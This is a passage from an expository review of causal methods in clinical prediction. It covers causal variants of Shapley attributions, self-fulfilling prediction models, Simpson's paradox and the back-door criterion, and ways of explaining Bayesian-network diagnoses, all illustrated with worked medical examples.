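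### Adding causal knowledge to attributions

If attributions mislead because they leave out causal structure, an obvious remedy is to add that structure. This requires causal knowledge, and Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) stress in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* that data alone are almost never enough to supply it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) requires the user to supply some of the missing knowledge, and *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) requires a full causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the graph from the data. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses no graph. Instead, it uses a neural network, trained on simulated datasets with known causal effects, to estimate the effect of every column in a new dataset. The four methods also measure different things.

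| Method | What it measures | What it must be given or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values (Heskes and colleagues) | Each input's effect on the model's score, including effects through other inputs | A rough causal order of the inputs. Where the order is unknown, whether a common cause or mutual influence links them |
| Causal SHAP (Ng and colleagues) | Credit for the score, weighted by each input's estimated causal effect on the outcome | No hidden variables that influence the data |
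| cc-Shapley (Martin and Haufe) | What each input reveals about the outcome when the other inputs are set by intervention | The causal graph, and no hidden confounders |
| FADO (Flaxman and colleagues) | How far setting each input would change the average outcome | Real data that resemble its training data, which came from 11 families of simulated causal models |

Causal Shapley values credit an input for the effects it has through mediators. They redefine $v(S)$ as the expected score after setting the inputs in $S$ by intervention, $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Setting "smoker" then raises the expected blood pressure and therefore the expected score, so smoking gets credit for that increase. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of bicycle hire in Washington, which predicted about 6,100 hires on an October day and 6,200 on a December day, both at around 13 degrees. Ordinary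 Shapley values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

Colliders need a different correction. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Their formula for the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 units and a diabetic patient who ate none. For a given reading, diabetes is less likely the more the patient ate, so ordinary Shapley values make a big breakfast look protective. According to Martin and Haufe, causal Shapley values do too. Their own method scores an input $X_j$ by $E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$, where $Y$ is the outcome. Setting the glucose reading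 by intervention cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. Their method would not correct the sign of age in Carriero and colleagues' simulation if the analyst had only hospital data, because the selection happened before the data reached the model.

Hidden confounders are the hardest problem for all four methods. Causal Shapley values would still give insulin a credit of 0.10 in the two-input example, because they measure effects on the score, and setting insulin raises the score. cc-Shapley would also give insulin credit, since being on insulin is a sign of kidney disease. Causal SHAP can do better when the data include the confounder. In a simulation where smoking and stress cause both lung cancer and coffee drinking, it gave coffee no credit, while a standard version of SHAP gave it a substantial share. But if the records omit diabetes, the algorithm cannot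 attribute the link between insulin and kidney disease to it, and may treat the link as causal.

Flaxman and colleagues tested nearly the same situation. They took real patient data, simulated outcomes that depended on a hidden confounder, and added a noisy copy of the confounder as a column. This column had no effect on the outcome, but FADO's estimates for it averaged between 0.34 and 0.81 standard deviations of the outcome, depending on the type of simulation. An ordinary regression's estimates were closer to zero, at 0.06 to 0.37. If the hospital recorded diabetes, the predictive model would probably make little use of insulin, and even ordinary SHAP values for insulin would be small. The choice of what to record may therefore matter more here than the choice of attribution method.

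There is little evidence on real outcomes. Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on data about irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They added inputs to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP's average AUROC was 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best rival methods. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and inputs that predict well score highly on this test whether or not they are causes.

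FADO has more evidence to support it. On new simulated datasets, its estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee did not design for this purpose. On 124 real randomised trials, the correlation between its estimates and the trial results was 0.85. However, randomisation removes confounding of the treatment, so these results do not show how well FADO works when treatment is confounded, which is the case that matters most for hospital records. Flaxman and colleagues themselves recommend using FADO to rank inputs, not to estimate the size of an effect, which a doctor would need to weigh benefits against side effects.

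### What model explanations are good for

Explanations of a predictive model are most useful for answering questions about the model itself. For example, Flaxman and colleagues used data from a marketing trial in which a retailer e-mailed some customers and recorded who visited its website. They added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome and trained a model on the modified data. The model's AUROC was 0.998, which could have been mistaken for good performance. SHAP ranked the copied column first, so anyone who checked would have found the mistake. A medical equivalent would be a billing code that staff enter only after making the diagnosis.

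FADO was less helpful here because it wrongly gave the copied column a large effect and found almost no effect for the e-mail. But even a perfect causal attribution would not show an auditor everything the model relies on. Causal SHAP gives no credit to an input with no causal path to the outcome, however heavily the model relies on it. Applied to the intensive care model that used visits from a priest to predict death, it would ideally give the visits no credit, and the auditor would not learn that the model depended on them. The auditor needs the plain attribution because it includes associations that are not causal.

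"Smallest change" explanations can serve the same purpose. In the law school example, whenever Wachter and colleagues asked what would give a black student an average score, the answer included changing the student's race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. Wachter and colleagues also suggest that people could use such explanations to find errors in their own records. A patient who learns that a lower potassium reading would not have set off the alarm has good reason to ask whether the laboratory mixed up the samples.

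Carriero and colleagues add that explanations can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. In their simulation, the strong association with insulin might lead someone to ask what else patients on insulin have in common, and so to identify diabetes. An auditor has to ask a similar question about every surprising input, because an attribution looks the same whether or not the pattern behind it will hold at another hospital.

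## How a causal graph turns patient data into a treatment effect

Doctors often use risk predictions to choose treatments. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* gives the example of QRISK, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for anyone with a score above 10%. The last section showed that explanations of such models are a poor guide to treatment. The predictions can also mislead doctors, even when they are accurate.

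### When risk predictions guide treatment

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from New Zealand. The PREDICT equations estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years, and their developers derived them from the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the equations give a risk of 11%. If her doctor changes the entry for the drugs to "no" and leaves everything else the same, the risk falls to 8%.

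The patient should not stop taking the drugs. Their link to heart disease is probably due to confounding, because doctors prescribe them to people who have had high blood pressure, and past high blood pressure raises the risk of heart disease. The equations include her current blood pressure but not her earlier episodes of high blood pressure.

Building a model only from people who do not take the drugs would not solve the problem, because it would use the same untreated people and again give a risk of about 8%. Developers quite often restrict their data to either treated or untreated people. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 mainly aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

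Leaving treatment out of the model causes a different problem. In the 1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals usually gave these patients intensive care, which worked. At home they would probably have done much worse than the model predicted.

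QRISK3, a version of the British calculator, has a similar weakness because its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the study period. Suppose a man's risk is 12% without a statin and 9% with one, and everyone like him in the data soon started taking one. The calculator would give him a risk of 9%, which is below the threshold for considering a statin, even though his risk is only that low if he takes one.

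The pneumonia model and QRISK3 predict what will happen to patients under the care that similar patients used to receive. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that most available models in its field are of this kind. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) blames clinical researchers' habit of treating prediction as a goal in itself instead of a step towards choosing a treatment.

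### Accurate models that do harm

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

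A hypothetical example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would think it had improved, although 20 more patients had died within six months.

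The reverse can also happen. If a model leads doctors to give an effective treatment to high-risk patients, fewer of them die, and their outcomes become more like everyone else's. The AUROC then falls, and the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking calibration would reveal a change, because the radiotherapy model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. A mismatch would also appear if the model had improved survival, so it doesn't by itself show that the model is harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where the change made no difference.

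The proofs cover a simple situation, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Simulations of the simple situation produced harmful self-fulfilling prophecies even without extreme treatment effects.

A self-fulfilling prophecy can also last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant recipients. If ECMO later improved enough to help these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

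The best way to find out whether a model helps patients is a trial that gives it to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and not to others. But Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, point out that running a new trial for every model update is usually infeasible. This makes it more important for developers to estimate the right quantity from the start, namely what would happen to patients under each treatment.

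### Calculating an effect from records

Suppose a hospital has the following records of 1,000 patients.

| Condition | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Overall, treated patients died almost twice as often as untreated ones. But within each group, severe and mild, treated patients died less often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

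Suppose first that doctors looked at how ill each patient was and mostly treated the severe cases. The causal graph then has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to death, and from treatment to death. In a causal Bayesian network, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

$$P(s,t,y) = P(s)\,P(t \mid s)\,P(y \mid s,t)$$

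Here $s$ is severity, $t$ is treatment and $y$ is whether the patient died. For example, half the patients were severe cases, doctors treated 80% of those, and 40% of the treated severe cases died. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, which matches the 160 deaths in the table.

Now imagine that the hospital treats everyone, written $do(T=t)$ with $t$ standing for "treated". The doctors' preference for treating severe cases no longer has any influence, so the factor $P(t \mid s)$ drops out. In the graph, this corresponds to deleting the arrow from severity to treatment. The other two factors stay the same, because treating everyone does not change how ill patients are beforehand or how a patient in a given condition responds. This leaves

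$$P(s,y \mid do(t)) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s,t)$$

Adding up the results for severe and mild patients gives the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_s P(y \mid s,t)\,P(s)$$

If everyone were treated, the death rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If no one were treated, it would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The treatment therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients.

The raw death rates combine the same four percentages with different weights. Of the treated patients, 80% were severe cases, so their death rate was 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. Only 20% of the untreated patients were severe cases, so their death rate was 18%. The raw comparison is between a mostly severe group and a mostly mild one, whereas the adjustment formula gives both groups the same mix.

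### The same records with a different graph

Suppose instead that the hospital treated every second patient to arrive, and that staff recorded severity the next day. Severity could not have influenced treatment, but treatment could have influenced severity. The arrow between them now points the other way, and the factors are

$$P(s,t,y) = P(t)\,P(s \mid t)\,P(y \mid s,t)$$

Treatment no longer has any causes in the graph, so an intervention removes only the factor $P(t)$. Summing over severity gives $P(y \mid do(t)) = P(y \mid t)$, so comparing the raw death rates gives the treatment effect. The death rate would be 33% if everyone were treated and 18% if no one were, so treatment causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients. It causes them by making more patients severely ill (80% of treated patients, compared with 20% of untreated ones). Adjusting for severity would hide this harm because it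 compares only patients who ended up equally ill.

The records are identical in the two cases, and more records with the same proportions would not show which conclusion is right. According to *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013), Lindley and Novick showed in 1981 that the same data can require opposite decisions depending on the context, but they did not describe the difference in causal terms. Pearl attributes this to the primitive state of causal language at the time, when they could not even express mathematically that a treatment does not change a patient's gender.

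### Choosing what to adjust for

Real graphs have more variables, which makes it harder to tell which ones to adjust for. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) provides a test called the back-door criterion, which concerns the paths between treatment and outcome. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the treatment. A back-door path can make treatment and outcome correlated even if the treatment has no effect.

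A set of variables $Z$ meets the back-door criterion if it satisfies two conditions:

- No variable in $Z$ is a direct or indirect effect of the treatment.
- $Z$ blocks every back-door path.

Adjusting for a confounder or a mediator on a path blocks that path. A path through a collider is already blocked, but adjusting for the collider or one of its effects can open it.

If $Z$ meets the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the treatment effect, with $Z$ in place of severity:

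$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid t,z)\,P(z)$$

This is an example of identification, which means showing that a causal quantity can be calculated from the available data under stated assumptions.

The PREDICT equations fail the test because past high blood pressure leaves a back-door path open between the drugs and heart disease. An analysis of the records of more than 17 million British adults broke the other condition. Van Geloven and colleagues recount that its model linked current smoking to a lower risk of death from Covid-19. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so its estimate probably left out part of the harm. The researchers who ran the analysis had warned against reading the result as causal, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

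Analysts do not have to measure everything that influences treatment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give an example in which socioeconomic status affects both a person's weight and whether she takes a drug, and weight affects recovery. The study did not record socioeconomic status, but adjusting for weight is enough because the only back-door path from the drug to recovery runs through socioeconomic status and then weight.

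Adjusting for something that staff recorded before treatment can also be a mistake. Suppose anxious patients are more likely to ask for a treatment and also report worse breathlessness, while lung damage causes both breathlessness and death. If these are the only links, the raw comparison is correct. Adjusting for breathlessness would distort it, because breathlessness is a collider, a variable affected by both anxiety and lung damage. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to show that the order of events does not determine which variables to adjust for.

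If no recorded variables meet the back-door criterion, a graph may show another way to calculate the effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell invent data in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and an unmeasured gene affects both smoking and cancer. They assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only through smoking. An analyst can then calculate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, and combine them. In these data, 54.75% of people would get cancer if everyone smoked and 50.25% if no one did, so smoking is harmful even though smokers have the lower cancer rate in the raw figures.

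### What the graph makes visible

In the 1,000-patient example, whether to treat depends on the direction of the arrow between treatment and severity. A predictive model trained on these records would estimate a severe patient's risk of death at 40% with treatment and 50% without it, whichever way the arrow pointed. A doctor might reasonably take this as a reason to treat. But if treatment influenced severity, it would kill more patients than it saved. A feature attribution would not reveal this, because it would be the same for either direction of the arrow.

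A causal graph shows the assumption behind the recommendation. A nurse who sees an arrow from severity to treatment can object that staff did not assess severity until the next day, even if she doesn't understand the adjustment formula. Finding out who is right requires evidence from outside the table, but people on the ward may know when severity was assessed.

Causal graphs offer a narrower kind of transparency than advocates sometimes suggest. Pearl states that his method tests whether the assumptions in a graph are sufficient for calculating an effect, not whether they are true. *Directed Acyclic Graphs in Decision-Analytic Modeling*, a 2025 commentary, supports using graphs in health economics because they can make a model's assumptions easier to see. It also lists obstacles, including unmeasured confounders, limited data and the difficulty of deciding what a graph should cover.

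The graph also does not show how the numbers were estimated. If severity is the only variable to adjust for, anyone can check the calculation by hand. But with 50 variables, hardly any two patients have the same values, so analysts have to estimate $P(y \mid t,z)$ with a statistical model, which may be a black box.

### Predictions under intervention

The figures of 22.5% and 30% are averages for all patients, but a doctor chooses treatment for one patient at a time. The doctor needs a prediction under intervention, an estimate of what would happen to a patient with particular characteristics if that patient received a particular treatment. This is written $P(y \mid do(t), x)$, where $y$ is the outcome, $t$ is the treatment, and $x$ is what the doctor knows about the patient when making the decision.

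If severity influenced treatment in the 1,000-patient example, a severe patient's risk of death is 40% with treatment and 50% without, and a mild patient's is 5% with treatment and 10% without. If treatment influenced severity instead, the doctor doesn't yet know how ill the patient will become when choosing a treatment, so the relevant risks for every patient are 33% with treatment and 18% without. Acting on these predictions need not make them wrong, because each one already specifies the treatment.

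Developers can produce predictions under intervention without drawing a graph, for example by using data from a randomised trial. Randomisation removes every arrow into the treatment, so there are no back-door paths and ordinary predictive methods are enough. However, van Geloven and colleagues caution that trials often have strict entry criteria and few participants. *From algorithms to action* adds that estimating effects for every relevant subgroup by averaging trial results would require too many patients to be feasible.

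Another way is to combine a treatment effect from published research with a model of patients' risks. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using the records of four million people in the UK. They illustrate the results with an imaginary 65-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model gave her a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 17.68% on blood pressure drugs and 15.32% off them, the same kind of reversal as in the PREDICT equations. When the team fixed the drugs' effect at a published causal estimate, her risk was 12.79% on the drugs and 17.25% off them.

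The model made another error at a hypothetical second visit, when Jane returned three months later with her blood pressure down to 120. It put her risk on the drugs at 11.05%, although nothing had changed except that the drugs had worked as expected. The model was counting part of their benefit twice, because the published effect already included the benefit of lower blood pressure. A graph makes this mistake easier to spot because it shows that blood pressure is a mediator. A corrected model kept using Jane's blood pressure from before treatment, and at both visits it put her risk at 13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without them. It did well in accuracy tests, but these tests assumed that the published effect was right.

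Statisticians can also write the assumption behind an adjustment in words or algebra, for instance that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated is unrelated to how each patient would fare with or without treatment. Pearl treats the back-door criterion as a graphical equivalent of this condition, and both lead to the same formula. The graph's advantage is in communication, because a clinician may find it easier to judge whether severity influenced treatment than whether the abstract condition holds.

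Some decisions do not require a prediction under intervention. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal models are at best useless and at worst harmful. They argue that a doctor can use such a model to find high-risk patients and then offer them something known to reduce risk on average. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. Clinicians can respond to a high score with further assessment, more frequent appointments or treatment for drug problems.

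This approach is reasonable when the extra help is unlikely to do harm and the patients resemble those it has been shown to benefit. It is riskier when doctors use a low score to withhold care, as in the pneumonia example, or when the patients with the best outlook benefit least, as in the radiotherapy example. Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that choosing between treatments by comparing a patient's risk under each one requires causal methods.

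## How a causal Bayesian network explains one patient's result

A doctor usually has to diagnose a patient before choosing a treatment. A causal Bayesian network can help with diagnosis too, because its graph and tables determine how each finding changes the probabilities of its possible causes.

### How evidence moves through a network

In an invented network with three variables, sepsis and dehydration are independent causes of low blood pressure, so an arrow runs from each of them to low blood pressure. Sepsis affects 10% of patients and dehydration 20%. Low blood pressure occurs in 5% of patients with neither condition, 70% of those with sepsis only, 50% of those with dehydration only and 90% of those with both. In 1,000 patients, these rates give the following numbers.

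| Condition | Patients | Low pressure | Normal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| Sepsis only | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Dehydration only | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Before anyone measures a patient's blood pressure, her probability of sepsis is 10%. If her pressure is low, the probability rises to 37%, because 74 of the 200 patients with low pressure have sepsis. If the doctor then learns that she is dehydrated, it falls to 17%, because only 18 of the 108 dehydrated patients in that group have sepsis. Dehydration could account for the low pressure by itself, so there is less reason to suspect sepsis. If a test had ruled out dehydration, the probability would have risen to 61%.

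*BayesL* (2025), a paper on checking Bayesian networks, distinguishes predictive reasoning from causes to effects, diagnostic reasoning from effects to causes, and intercausal reasoning from one cause to another. Intercausal reasoning depends on a collider, an effect that the causes share, which here is blood pressure. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks* that this kind of reasoning can make these networks counter-intuitive. Of the 200 dehydrated patients, 20 have sepsis, the same 10% as among patients in general, so learning that a patient is dehydrated doesn't change the doctor's estimate of the chance of sepsis until she knows the blood pressure.

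A normal blood pressure reading lowers the probability of sepsis from 10% to 3.25% (26 of 800 patients). But if a doctor uses a drug to make the pressure normal without measuring it first, the probability stays at 10%. The drug determines the pressure, so a normal reading is not evidence about sepsis or dehydration.

Confusing the two could be dangerous. Suppose a patient's pressure was low, staff gave her the drug, and her pressure is now normal. If someone enters the new reading as an ordinary observation, the network will calculate a 3.25% probability of sepsis, and the doctor may stop looking for an infection. The correct probability is still 37%, because the first reading is still evidence of sepsis and the drug did not treat the infection. To calculate this correctly, the network needs separate variables for the pressure before and after the drug.

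### Putting the reasoning into words

Medical networks usually have more variables than a small table can show. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that predicts coagulopathy, a blood-clotting disorder, during an injured patient's first ten minutes in hospital. The paper's algorithm explains a prediction in three steps. It first lists the findings that matter most and whether each supports the prediction, then the intermediate variables through which they act, and finally the effect of each finding on those variables.

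To measure how much a finding matters, the algorithm removes it and recalculates the probability. It compares the probabilities with and without the finding, $p_i$ and $q_i$, using the Hellinger distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The sum covers every state of the target, such as "sepsis" and "no sepsis". A change from 90% to 91% counts for more than a change from 50% to 51% because 90% is closer to certainty.

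The probability of sepsis is 17% for the dehydrated patient with low blood pressure. If the dehydration were unknown, the probability would be 37%, a distance of 0.16. If the blood pressure were unknown, it would be 10%, a distance of 0.07. Together, the two findings raised the probability from 10% to 17%, so low blood pressure supports the increase and dehydration counts against it.

To find the intermediate variables, the algorithm starts with the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. It keeps those that are unobserved and lie on an open path from the evidence. In the trauma network, these are oxygen supply to the tissues and the severity of tissue injury.

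One example is a patient with an 11% risk of coagulopathy, which in relative terms is 14% higher than the average trauma patient's risk. The table shows how the algorithm classified each finding.

| Finding | Raised risk of coagulopathy | Normal oxygen supply | Severe tissue injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 ml of fluids before hospital | Supports, "very important" | Not listed | Not listed |
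| Consciousness score of 5 (the scale runs from 3 to 15) | Supports, "very important" | Not listed | Partially supports |
| Blood in the chest | Supports, "very important" | Does not support | Partially supports |
| High-energy injury | Supports | Not listed | Partially supports |
| Systolic blood pressure of 168 | Does not support | Supports | Not listed |
| No long bone fracture | Does not support | Supports | Partially supports |
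| Lactate of 0.9 | Does not support | Supports | Not listed |

The intermediate variables make the prediction much easier to understand. The patient has a 49% probability of severe tissue injury, more than three times the average, but a 95% probability of a normal oxygen supply. The risk is close to average because the two largely cancel out, which a list of findings alone would not show.

Some of the labels are confusing, however. The algorithm calls a supporting finding "very important" if removing it would change the prediction more than removing all the evidence would. All the evidence together barely changed this patient's risk, so a finding could get the label fairly easily. An earlier paper on the method, Kyrimi and Marsh's *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks*, describes a patient whose risk was 98% below average. Nine findings supported that prediction,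 but none was "very important" because the total change was so large. It is also odd that the absence of a fracture "partially supports" severe injury. "Partially" means that the finding makes some grades of injury more likely and others less likely, in a pattern that only partly matches the overall change.

To test the algorithm, Kyrimi and colleagues asked 16 clinicians to rank the information in ten cases by importance. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings that the clinician had mentioned. This is a lenient test, because extra findings in the explanation did not count against it and the team used only cases that the network had classified correctly. It also measures agreement with clinicians, not whether the explanation describes the network's calculation well. (The clinicians trusted the predictions no more with the explanation than without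 it.)

The algorithm can also miss important findings. If a patient takes two drugs, either of which is certain to stop the blood from clotting, removing one from the evidence changes nothing because the other is still there. The algorithm therefore gives both an impact of zero. Starting with no evidence and adding each finding by itself would detect both drugs, but it would miss dehydration in the sepsis example, which has no effect until the blood pressure is known. Testing every combination of findings would solve the problem, but the time needed grows exponentially with the number of findings, and trauma teams need an answer quickly.

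### Describing separate paths

A single finding can affect a prediction by more than one route. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) uses a small teaching network about lung disease in which bronchitis causes breathlessness directly. Bronchitis is also a sign that the patient smokes, and smoking can cause lung cancer, which causes breathlessness too. SHAP's single number for bronchitis would not show which route mattered more.

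Sevilla's method finds the paths from the evidence to the target, scores each one and describes the strongest in words. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, the explanation is that the X-ray is evidence of a lung disease, and that a lung disease without tuberculosis is evidence of lung cancer. The method presents the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis together because their combined effect differs from what their separate effects would suggest. In the sepsis example, low blood pressure and dehydration would also need to be presented together.

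The method uses "causes" when a step follows an arrow and "is evidence that" when a step goes against one. This helps separate causes from signs, which a list of important findings does not do. But the wording depends entirely on the graph, so an arrow pointing the wrong way would produce a false causal claim, worded just as confidently. The strength labels can also mislead. In one example, the step from smoking to lung cancer is labelled a "weak inference", partly because bronchitis is uncertain evidence that the patient smokes. A reader could easily conclude instead that smoking is a weak cause of cancer.

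Sevilla tested the method by using the paths to estimate probabilities and comparing the results with those of a standard algorithm. In ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, the average error over 200 random questions was 8.6 percentage points, compared with 22.4 when the evidence was ignored. For one question in 20, the error was at least 37 points. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) reports later tests of a version of the method on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. Average errors ranged from 7 to 14 points, and the estimates tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. However, their rank correlation with the standard algorithm's results was at least 0.92. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which paths to show than for telling a doctor how much each one matters.

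The calculation also slows down quickly as networks grow, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables. In their own survey, mostly of people with computing backgrounds, participants preferred this method to Kyrimi's. Because the method makes errors, its explanation of a Bayesian network may only approximate the network's calculation, a common complaint about explanations of black boxes.

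### Explaining the patient's condition

Both methods explain how the evidence changed a probability. Kyrimi and colleagues chose this aim because they wanted clinicians to trust the prediction. But it makes the result a model explanation, even if the model is causal. The trauma patient's low consciousness score supports the prediction of coagulopathy without necessarily causing the disorder. The list of findings also does not show whether the fluids contributed by diluting the blood or whether paramedics gave them because the patient was already bleeding heavily.

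A causal explanation of a patient's result has to address what would have happened without the suspected cause. Suppose a patient has sepsis and low blood pressure but is not dehydrated. Would her pressure have been normal without the sepsis? Among patients who are not dehydrated, 70% have low pressure with sepsis and 5% without it. At most 5 of every 70 patients like her would therefore have had low pressure without sepsis, so the probability that hers would have been normal is between 93% and 100%. If she were dehydrated, the rates of low pressure would be 90% with sepsis and 50% without it, and the probability would be only 44% to 56%.

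The answers are ranges because the tables do not show which patients would have had low pressure in both situations. *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs* (Sick and Dürr, 2025) describes a similar problem as a fundamental limitation of causal models with graded variables, such as a disability score. The ranges still answer a question about the patient that neither explanation method addresses.

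A network can produce many true statements of this kind, and someone has to choose among them. Butz and colleagues give the example of a person with heartburn after eating fried chicken. Less stomach acid would have prevented it, and so would eating a banana instead. Stomach acid is the more direct cause, but the person can act only on the advice to eat a banana.

### Causal models can be hard to read

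Kyrimi and colleagues write that a Bayesian network is not a black box, but accept that its reasoning can be hard to follow. For example, an expert could look up any of ALARM's 509 probabilities and decide whether it was reasonable, but working out how 20 findings combine to produce one prediction is much harder. Individual tables can also become unreadable, since a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows.

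Some causal models replace the tables with neural networks. *TabSCM* (2026), a method for generating artificial data from a causal graph, calculates continuous variables from their causes using diffusion models, a type of neural network best known for generating images. A doctor looking at such a graph could see that age affects recovery, and could object if an arrow were missing. But she could not check the size or shape of any effect, such as whether the chance of recovery falls steadily with age or drops sharply after 80. For this reason, Sick and Dürr describe the neural causal models before theirs as black boxes.

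A causal forest does not need a graph. It estimates how a treatment's effect varies between patients by averaging the results of many decision trees, often thousands. If the analyst has measured and included the right confounders, it may estimate the effects well. But the doctor receives only a number, such as a four-point reduction in risk, and nobody can follow all the trees that produced it. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) notes that complex causal models need interpreting, as other complex models do, and that analysts often use versions of SHAP for this.

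A model can also be readable without being causal. Suppose someone redraws the sepsis network with arrows from blood pressure to sepsis and dehydration, and another from sepsis to dehydration. The redrawn network could still answer every question about observations correctly, like Pearl and Russell's network with an arrow from smoke to fire. But it would wrongly predict that using a drug to set blood pressure to normal would reduce the probability of sepsis from 10% to 3.25%.

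Causal and interpretable are therefore separate properties.

### Models designed to be both

Zapata Gonzalez tried to combine the two by expressing each variable in a causal graph as a readable function of its direct causes. The function is either a generalised additive model, which draws a curve for each cause and adds up their contributions, or a short formula fitted to the data by symbolic regression.

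The first test used simulated data from a factory in which batch size affects both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. Given all the variables and no graph, symbolic regression found a simple formula based on productivity and the number of workers that predicted energy use with an error of 0.75%. But when the formula was used to predict what would happen if every batch had 300 units, the error was 42%, because the calculation changed the batch size but not the number of workers. With the causal graph, symbolic regression recovered nearly all of the true formula, and the error on the same question was 0.34%.

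The second test, on four simulated benchmark datasets, was much less encouraging. Models with a causal graph predicted the results of interventions with errors of 104% to 109%, compared with 112% to 116% for models without one. All did worse than a model that always predicted zero, which would have an error of 100% on this measure. Zapata Gonzalez concludes that the causal models allow reliable what-if analysis, which is true of the factory but not of these datasets. The additive model, which is easier to read, was almost as accurate as the best neural network. In both tests, the models were given the correct causal graph. Neither test used medical data, and nobody tested whether people could understand the results.

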